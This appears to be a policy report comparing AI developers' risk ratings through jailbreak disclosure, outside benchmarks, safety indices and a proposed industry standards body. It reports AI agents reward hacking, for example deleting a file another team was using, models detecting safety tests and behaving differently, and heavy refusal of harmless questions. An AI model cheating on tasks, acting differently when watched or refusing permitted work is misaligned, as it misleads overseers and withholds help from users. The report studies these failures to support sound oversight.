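Anthropic's experience in June partly supports both sides. The company had a filter for the Amazon technique in less than three weeks, which suggests that blocking a single jailbreak doesn't always take long. But working that quickly meant more false alarms, and the company thinks no developer can make a model fully resistant. Even if Google is right that the underlying weakness will take years to fix, it could accept detailed reports in the meantime.

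Developers have a sound reason to want some secrecy, because criminals can use a powerful jailbreak if a researcher publishes it before the fix is ready. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and object only to agreements that last indefinitely and cover problems that have already been fixed.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that a developer can run one without such agreements. Anyone can submit a jailbreak, tell other affected developers about it, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for submissions, though, and Anthropic kept the stricter terms for biological and other weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, since Anthropic set up the cyber programme after the suspension had made its handling of cyber jailbreaks a public issue.

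### Appeals, override counts and a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to publish criteria detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. The Forum's framework partly meets this request for cyber jailbreaks, but there is no equivalent yet for biological ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want researchers who disagree with a grade to be able to appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish how often it did so.

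Suppose researchers send Alder 200 jailbreaks in a year and appeal 20 of its grades. The experts side with the researchers 12 times, and Alder overrules the experts in 9 of those cases. Readers who see all four numbers learn that Alder rejected three quarters of the corrections. If Alder publishes only the 9 overrides, readers can't tell whether it rejects most corrections or just gets a lot of reports. Birch, which ignores reports and never grades anything, would publish a count of zero. Developers should publish the number of reports, gradings and appeals along with the overrides.

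Appeals also depend on finders who know what grade their jailbreak received and care enough to challenge it. Appeals can't correct the grade of a jailbreak that the developer's own staff found and under-rated. An expert could check some of these grades by regrading a random sample of the developer's internal findings.

In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would move grading from developers to a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that receives jailbreak reports year-round. It would vet the people who submit them, grade each jailbreak on a standard scale, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would then have a limited period to prepare fixes before the finder could publish. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

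A clearinghouse would come closer to a shared registry than either of the draft scales. It would see jailbreaks of several companies' models side by side, so it could notice when Alder and Birch each used the other's weakness to excuse their own. It could also test every technique equally before scoring its breadth. Its independence would need protection, because participating developers would fund the rewards. Its store of working jailbreaks would also be an attractive target for thieves. FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, tests models for many developers and is the kind of specialist a clearinghouse might hire, so it could benefit from the proposal.

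A small version of the reporting system already exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to FLARE-AI, a free, open-source tool that researchers at six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released in July. It sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. Using CERT/CC means the researchers do not have to build a new institution and earn developers' trust from scratch. But FLARE-AI is at an early stage, and developers can choose whether to engage with its reports.

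## Outside ratings that compare developers

A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would test every developer's models in the same way, and several outside organisations already run common tests. The organisation running the test picks the questions, decides how much effort to put into testing and interprets the results for every developer, so Alder can't lower its risk rating by testing lazily or moving a threshold. But the organisation's choices may favour some developers, it may depend on the companies it rates, and Alder can still train its model for the test.

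### What it costs to get past a model's safeguards

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models under the same conditions. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* defines as techniques that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or hacking. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find one.

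| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for one that worked in every field |

The top and bottom of the table differ by a factor of at least 240. System cards would not have shown this difference, because developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their own previous model.

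The dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, but once somebody publishes one, other attackers can use it for free. A technique that works on 70% of requests doesn't count, although an attacker might need only one answer. FAR.AI also warns that its figures are optimistic because they assume an attacker who makes little effort, and that expert attackers could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks on some models.

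The leaderboard doesn't test Anthropic's claim that Fable 5's new filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report, because Anthropic described that technique as a narrow jailbreak and FAR.AI counted only broad ones. A model can therefore rank first and still have the kind of flaw that led to Fable 5 being taken off the market.

The leaderboard also leaves out how much harm someone could do with each model after bypassing its safeguards. A model that is easy to jailbreak but has little knowledge of biology may be less dangerous than a well-defended model with a lot of it. To rate capability, an outsider has to test the model without its filters, and only the developer can switch those off for a closed model.

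### Gray Swan's tracker and its links to OpenAI

Gray Swan, a company that tests and sells security for AI systems, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker covers far more models, with 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, though no model has a result on every benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Google's Gemini 4 Neon has 8.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. Gray Swan puts each model through 25 such scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists the results:

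| Model or group | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for similar models are less precise than they look. Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. Rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of its behavior.

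The ranking changes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the gap is even wider. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst.

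Readers have to check the units before comparing benchmarks. Astra's 2.9% on safeguards against biological misuse isn't directly comparable to Argon's 2.3% for prompt injection, because the biology figure is the chance of failure in a single attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.971¹⁵, or about 36%.

Gray Swan's independence is harder to judge. According to Faisal, it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells developers private evaluations of models before release, as advertised in Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. These can include comparisons with rival models. Some of the companies in the public table are therefore customers or potential customers.

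One of Gray Swan's founders also has a tie to OpenAI. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* lists Zico Kolter as co-founder and chief scientist. OpenAI appointed Kolter to its board in August 2024 and soon made him chair of the board's safety committee, which oversees the company's decisions about its own risk tiers. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* also describes him as an OpenAI board member. A senior figure at the outside rater has therefore had a duty to the company whose model ranks first for reward hacking.

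None of this shows that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI. FAR.AI's separate test also put OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of Google and xAI, though FAR.AI tests models for developers too. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection even though Nvidia had developed 12 benchmarks with Gray Swan. A shared registry that used these scores should still state Kolter's role beside every OpenAI entry and whether he takes any part in scoring.

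### How scoring rules change the ranking

A model that refuses every request is useless, but it would get a perfect score on a test of refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another common test on the same day as Gray Swan's tracker. To deal with this problem, the test combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the refusals.

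Suppose refusing harmful requests counts for 70% of the score and answering harmless ones counts for 30%. Alder's model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, so it scores 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 60 = 86.6. Birch's model refuses 90% and answers 95%, so it scores 91.5. Birch ranks higher although its model answers five times as many harmful requests. That ranking may suit a company choosing a chatbot, but it is wrong for a registry that rates risk.

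Artificial Analysis tests closed models as their developers serve them, filters included, and open-weight models without any separate safety filter. The results fairly represent what a determined attacker would face, since anyone who runs an open model can leave the filter off, but they are unfair to a developer that publishes a good filter with its weights. Artificial Analysis drew up its list of risks with Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies, some of which sell models and so helped decide which risks to cover first. The list started with harms that almost everyone condemns and left bias and manipulation for later.

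MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, grades systems against a reference system instead. Its AILuminate benchmark measures how often a system gives an unsafe answer. The reference does so about 15.4% of the time, judging by the grade boundaries in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*:

| Grade | Unsafe answers | Compared with the reference |
|---|---:|---|
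| Poor | Over 46.3% | More than 3 times as many |
| Fair | 23.1% to 46.3% | 1.5 to 3 times as many |
| Good | 7.7% to 23.1% | Half to 1.5 times as many |
| Very Good | 0.1% to 7.7% | Less than half as many |
| Excellent | Under 0.1% | Almost none |

For the jailbreak version, MLCommons graded 39 systems twice, once on ordinary harmful requests and once with jailbreaks. Under attack, 29 systems fell by one grade and six fell by two. No system got better than Good. Four systems kept their grade, although MLCommons says that no system's jailbreak score equalled its safety rating. A system can almost triple its rate of unsafe answers, from 8% to 23%, and still be graded Good.

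MLCommons removed the systems' names from these results and gave no reason on the results page. The most likely reason is that the test was still immature. When MLCommons later published a new way to classify attacks, it criticised existing jailbreak tests for relying on informal collections of techniques that others couldn't reproduce. A vendor could have dropped a grade just because the collection contained more of the attacks its system handled badly. Publishing the names would also have shown attackers which systems were weakest, and some vendors might have stopped cooperating.

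The anonymous results still show that jailbreaks weaken nearly every system. But a hospital can't use the results to avoid a system rated Poor, and its vendor loses no customers. The later release contained a method but no new grades.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results on the same day in August. They agreed to use models already on sale, and each relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the tests could run. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

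Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, including work on weapons, but that o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved as well as Claude or better overall. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

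The most credible results are those that favored the competitor. Anthropic gained nothing commercially by praising o3, nor did OpenAI by reporting its own models' mistakes. Each company also had a reason not to exaggerate, because it knew the other was about to publish and could exaggerate in return.

Both companies warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. Each had developed its tests on its own models and knew how to get the best from those models. If Anthropic had already fixed a fault in Claude that one of its tests had found, Claude would have an advantage on that test. The models were also already on sale, so a bad result couldn't delay a launch. Rivals may be much less frank about a model that is about to be released.

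The exercise was a pilot, and it is unclear whether the two companies have repeated it. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told TechCrunch that he wanted such collaboration to be more regular. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service. An OpenAI co-founder said this was unrelated to the tests, but the cutoff showed how easily a competitor can withdraw the access that mutual testing needs.

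### Grades for companies instead of models

Two indices rate what developers disclose and how they behave. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, checks whether a company has published each of 100 pieces of information about its main model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed much less about their models' risks than about their capabilities, which suggests that the penalty for silence isn't yet large enough to cause unraveling.

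The drop of 18 points exaggerates the change in behaviour, because the 2025 index used new criteria and added companies that disclose little. A high score means only that a company has published a lot. A developer can earn a point for reporting a test result, whether it is alarming or reassuring, and can lose the point by keeping the result private.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades conduct more broadly. Staff at the institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

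| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
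| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Letter grades can make a small difference look large. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI fell 0.02 short, so it appears to have dropped a full step since the previous edition. xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05.

Other objections to the grades are stronger than the one about rounding. Reviewers could weigh the indicators in each area as they liked, and the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody can trace a low grade to one answer as they can with a software severity score. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing are whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which the institute organised. A developer could reject that call and still have sound safety practices. The institute says the reviewers had no conflicts of interest,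 but several are prominent campaigners on AI risk.

The index also depends on the companies' honesty. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are true. If Alder enters a false low tier in its system card, the experts will grade Alder on that tier. SaferAI's study of safety frameworks also put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but this agreement adds little reassurance because the index took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI.

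### Who pays evaluators, who lets them in and who may publish

An evaluator that uses an ordinary paid account can publish without anyone's permission, but it sees only what any customer sees, and the developer can close the account. An evaluator that wants to test the model before release or with its filters off, or to see internal records, has to ask the developer. As a result, the evaluators with the best evidence are usually the easiest for a developer to silence.

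METR illustrates the trade-off between access and independence. It takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but they give it free access to models. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because METR had seen sensitive information. METR said none of its other published reports had this condition. Readers can't check whether OpenAI asked for significant changes.

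The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) described outside reviews of frontier models as "far from independent". For the 2026 edition, the institute asked companies whether each evaluator had financial or governance ties to them or depended on them commercially. Kolter's seat on OpenAI's board is a governance tie, and Gray Swan's sales to developers are a financial one.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment on pollution which suggests that how auditors are paid greatly affects what they report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported many plants as just within the legal limit when they were above it. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator, which assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid them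 a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their emissions.

A registry could copy the Gujarat arrangement by charging every developer a fee and choosing its evaluator at random. Gujarat had many auditors and a pollution limit that anyone with the right instrument could check. Few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risk, so random selection would soon give developers the same evaluators again. Repeating a test would also take much longer than repeating a chimney reading.

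Access also depends on company staff who explain the records to outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another research group, examine its internal records of the incident.

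Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying managers told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He says they gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. The researchers believe the real reason OpenAI punished them was that they raised safety concerns, and they feared it would use the dismissals to pull back from METR.

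OpenAI rejects this. In a statement of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found that all three broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what their public letter described. It denied that anyone had lost a job for raising concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

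Outsiders can't settle the dispute because OpenAI hasn't published what the researchers allegedly did. The blogger Zvi wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, but these commenters hadn't seen the evidence. OpenAI continued with outside evaluation, and by mid-November Zvi's *AI #195* referred to its new "somewhat embedded evaluators".

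The dismissals could discourage cooperation whichever account is true. An employee who doesn't know which disclosure led to Korbak's dismissal will probably answer an evaluator's next question more cautiously. A written agreement between a registry and its members should therefore list the records that evaluators may see and protect staff who hand them over.

### Models that recognise or prepare for a test

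An independent evaluator can still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently during testing. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *AI safety*.

Suppose Alder's model cheats on 20% of real tasks, but recognises three quarters of test tasks and never cheats on those. It will cheat on 5% of the test. Birch's model cheats on 10% of real tasks and never recognises a test, so it also cheats on 10% of the test. Without either developer misreporting anything, the common test ranks Alder ahead, although its model cheats twice as often in real use.

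This makes the low rates at the top of Gray Swan's table hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs there, but in Anthropic's own tests it was more likely than most of the company's other recent models to say it suspected a test. Its cheating rate in ordinary work could be higher. An evaluator could check by comparing test results with logs of real use, but the developer holds those logs.

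Developers can also train for a test they know. Chatbot rankings show the risk, although they don't measure safety. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that Meta privately tried 27 versions of its models on LMArena, a popular site where users vote for the better of two answers, before releasing Llama 4. Meta then promoted a version there that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. A developer that could take a safety test 27 times and publish its best score would look safer than an equally safe developer that took it once.

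Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop developers from preparing for them, and FAR.AI holds back some of its attacks. Artificial Analysis relies on four public evaluations and one of its own, so most of its questions are easier to prepare for. When a model is closed, even private items are partly exposed, because the evaluator has to send each one to the developer's servers. A developer that keeps its logs can find the questions and train its next model on them.

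Preparation isn't always bad. FAR.AI published a minimum standard listing the types of attack that a frontier model should withstand, and it hopes developers will build defences against them. If Alder's new filter stops a whole class of attacks, Alder deserves its better score. If the filter only blocks the test's examples, new attacks of the same kind will still work. An evaluator can tell the difference by replacing part of the test each time and comparing the model's results on old and new items.

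## Industry plans for a common scale and a standards body

Outside tests rank models on particular tasks, but each developer still assigns its own model to a risk tier, using its own scale. Researchers and industry bodies have been working towards common tiers since 2025, and three of the largest developers now plan to set up an organisation that could maintain them.

### The Oxford design for common tiers

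The most developed design comes from the June 2025 memo by Caputo and colleagues. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, had invited experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to lay the groundwork for what it called a gold standard. The memo doesn't list the participants or their employers, so readers can't tell which developers took part or what they agreed to.

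The tiers would be based on expected harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. One illustration has four tiers: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. An 85% chance of a fairly trivial harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the trivial harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable. To produce such figures, raters would have to estimate who might misuse a model and how well those people could get past its safeguards. Caputo and colleagues suggest that government institutes supply the information about attackers, because companies are badly placed to collect it.

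Where raters can't put a number on a danger, they would describe a few representative disasters and rate the model by how far it could take each one. If that proved impossible, they would rate capabilities alone. Caputo and colleagues think hacking is a good candidate for numbers, because victims already report attacks and minor AI-assisted attacks should appear before major ones. Loss of control over an AI system is a poor candidate. A "dangerous" rating could therefore reflect estimated dollar losses for hacking, but a scenario that experts found plausible for loss of control. A registry would need a separate column for each danger and a note of the method behind each rating.

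Developers would also rate each model more than once. They would forecast its tier before training, from the planned computing power, data and design, then rate it at checkpoints during training, before release, and whenever conditions changed afterwards. Safeguards would follow the same schedule. If Alder forecast that its next model would be dangerous, it would protect the weights against theft from the first day of training and start preparing filters for the release. If a checkpoint looked worse than the forecast, Alder would add more protection. After release, a new jailbreak or a more skilled criminal group could move the model up a tier. Developers would have to recheck old models too, perhaps by testing one from each group of similar models.

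This schedule makes under-rating harder. If Alder forecasts "dangerous" and later enters "risky", an auditor can ask what changed. The safety buffer would also grow with the tier, so Alder would need stronger evidence to keep a model out of the top tier than out of a lower one. But competitors would most like to see the early forecasts.

The memo left basic choices open, including the number of tiers and the boundaries between them. Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, but they offer only starting points for learning what the public would accept, such as surveys of the people affected. They would leave a model's benefits out of the rating until somebody can measure those benefits properly. The participants agreed that the present mix of company, government and outside risk management is probably not the best.

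The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compared five developers' frameworks with international standards for risk management. Experts write such standards by consensus, recognised bodies approve them, and revisions come every few years. One developer would find it hard to quietly redefine a tier set this way, but the tier could be badly out of date by its first revision, given how often developers have rewritten their own frameworks.

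### How much the Frontier Model Forum has settled

The Forum's June 2025 report on thresholds didn't set common levels and left even the choice of baseline open.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gets closer to a common scale, but for hacking only. It draws on discussions among the members and reports that their frameworks typically contain versions of two thresholds. A model crosses one if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out a whole attack by itself. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of unknown flaws as a major warning sign. The wording still varies a good deal:

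| Developer | What a model must do to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without help |
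| Meta, Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through fraud and scams |

Suppose Birch's model helps a computer science graduate find new flaws and exploit them automatically, but gets stuck when it works alone. It crosses Amazon's threshold but not Meta's Cyber 1. Whether it crosses Anthropic's depends on the meaning of "significantly", which the Forum concedes nobody has defined. If novices complete 10% of practice attacks without the model and 25% with it, one developer could call that significant while another waited for 50%, and both would be following their own rules. The Forum recommends agreeing on a definition, and on what counts as "state of the art" security, since several thresholds depend on how well defended the target is.

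The Forum also prefers a different kind of measurement from the Oxford group. It considers estimates of future risk too uncertain to use reliably and reports that most frameworks rely on capability thresholds instead. It suggests using the amount of computing power used in training to identify models that deserve attention, then comparing each one with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable. A registry could use this procedure fairly easily, because an outsider with access to both models could repeat the comparison. The comparison might show that a model is better at hacking than the reference, but someone would still have to decide how dangerous that makes it.

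The members broadly agree on which abilities to watch for, but not on how much of each is too much. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found in July that the frameworks of five leading developers still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

### The Forum's information-sharing agreement

Information sharing is one of the Frontier Model Forum's three core mandates. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The last category comes closest to a risk rating, but Alder could warn Birch about an alarming capability in its new model without revealing the model's tier. The announcement didn't list tiers among the things members would share.

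The information goes to members, and little is publicly known about how often they use the agreement or what they have exchanged. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions one example of cooperation among the same companies, a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese actors from copying their models. This is weak evidence that they would share bad ratings, because all three gain from the cooperation and none has to admit that its own product is dangerous. American nuclear operators also keep their ratings among themselves, but an inspection team produces each rating, so a plant's owner can't leave it out.

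### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-backed body to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. According to ETV Bharat (2026), he suggested either a public-private partnership or a self-regulator, and compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, 2026).

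By then the government's part in the plan was in trouble. The White House had drafted an executive order to set up a public-private body, but the order failed. 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, while Stan writes that the order didn't win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved. On 24 September The Information reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight.

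The companies' working name for the body is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Most of what is known about its structure comes from unnamed sources. It would also turn each company's voluntary safety promises into specific standards of practice, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Of the body's tasks, this is the most likely to produce a common scale. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to agree on what evidence shows that a model is below a biological risk threshold, they would probably have to agree on the threshold too.

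The working group hasn't decided whether the Authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some, but some members of the group think the Center lacks the resources for increasingly complex work and want to add more tests. If the Authority doesn't test models, it will have to trust developers' results or rely on the auditors it certifies.

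Membership is undecided too. 李 reports that the first round of assessments probably won't include Meta or many developers of open models, though the Authority could include them once their models met a capability benchmark that it would set itself.

The people under consideration to run the standards body include Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, who worked on technology policy in the Trump and Biden White Houses, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano are candidates for scientific adviser. The companies hadn't approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the field well, but both would have conflicts of interest. If Barnes took the post and stayed at METR, she would help set the qualifications for organisations like her own. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the Commerce Department's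 testing centre.

The launch was planned for around the turn of the year, but by early December there was no news of it. The latest first-hand account, OpenAI's September statement, describes work in progress, so it is too early to treat the Authority as a functioning body.

### What FINRA can do that a voluntary body can't

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by the brokerage industry, which is why it appeals to AI developers. Its power comes from federal law, which requires almost any firm that trades securities for the public to belong. FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members, fine them, bar individual brokers and expel firms, and an expelled firm generally can't keep dealing with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA's bylaws require more board members from outside the industry than from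 inside it.

Suppose a Standards Authority auditor doubts Alder's low rating and asks for its test logs. If the Authority had FINRA's powers, Alder could lose its business by refusing. In a voluntary body, Alder could resign and keep selling its model, though it would suffer some embarrassment and perhaps lose a few customers who insist on certified suppliers. The members could agree by contract to pay fines, but Stan reports that they have not set out any enforcement powers.

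FINRA also runs a shared register, in which firms record their brokers' employment, customer complaints and disciplinary history. Other firms consult it before hiring, and the public can search much of it. When a broker leaves, the firm normally has 30 days to file the reason. The firm has some incentive to be vague, since the broker might sue for defamation. An AI developer might similarly fear that a frank entry would help someone suing it for negligence. FINRA can punish late or false filings, but a standards body would find that much harder if its members could leave freely.

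Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and auditing rather than a regulator under White House control. FINRA is an awkward precedent for this view because, although it is separate from the White House, it depends on a federal agency for much of its authority.

### The charge that the body would be a cartel

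Two days before OpenAI confirmed the plan, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of behaving like a cartel. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies writing them for everyone else.

Gomez compares the situation to credit ratings. In 1975 the SEC designated three firms whose bond ratings would count under its capital rules, and it never published criteria for other firms to qualify. Borrowers paid the firms for ratings. According to Gomez, there were still only three approved firms 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

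The comparison fits the Authority's plan to certify auditors. If the Authority approved a handful of firms under vague criteria and let developers hire them, it would recreate both the closed market and the conflict of interest. It could avoid much of this by publishing the criteria, certifying anyone who met them and paying auditors from a common fund. The comparison fits the standards themselves less well, because no federal rule yet requires anyone to follow them.

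Cohere's objection is partly commercial, since it competes with the three companies and would probably find compliance harder to afford. But it signed November's Paris call for common technical standards, which also commits companies to permit some independent testing, according to BetaKit.

Developers of open models have a more specific worry, which is that others could write the standards without them and they would have to meet those standards later. If the Authority required developers to cut off access within an hour of a severe jailbreak, Alder could comply because it runs its model on its own servers, but a developer that has published its weights can't recall the copies. The rule may be sensible, but it would also remove one of Alder's competitors, and Alder would have helped to write it. Leaving open models out of the registry wouldn't solve the problem, because readers couldn't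 see some of the models that are hardest to control.

In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their private wire connections to an outside dealer without giving him a hearing. If customers came to require the Authority's certificate, the Authority could face a similar ruling for refusing one to a rival firm without giving reasons or allowing an appeal.

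Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended coordination by saying it would give companies enough time to do the work safely. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* also quotes him as saying people get very scared at any implication that some in the industry might not do the right thing. That is a reason to have standards, but it doesn't answer Gomez's question about who should write them. A better defence is that the three companies hold much of the evidence about the most capable models and the White House told them to go first.

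Other critics think the plan is too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules instead of voluntary standards. 李 quotes someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubted that such organisations solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body in response to public worry. Gomez would leave the solutions to governments and the public, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

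### Why unreleased ratings are sensitive under competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrict competition. Competitors may share information, but courts consider what they share, how recent and detailed it is, whether the public can see it too, and whether sharing it helps them raise prices or hold back products. Sharing is riskier in a market with few sellers, such as frontier AI.

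A risk rating can reveal a company's plans, even though it seems harmless compared with a price list. Suppose Alder files a forecast in May that the model it starts training on 1 June will be at level 4. Birch knows that training a model of that size takes about four months and that testing level 4 safeguards takes another three, so Alder can't release before January. Birch had planned to launch in November at a low price to get ahead of Alder, but now it can delay, or charge more until Alder releases its model. Customers are worse off and no one is safer, even though the two companies never made an agreement.

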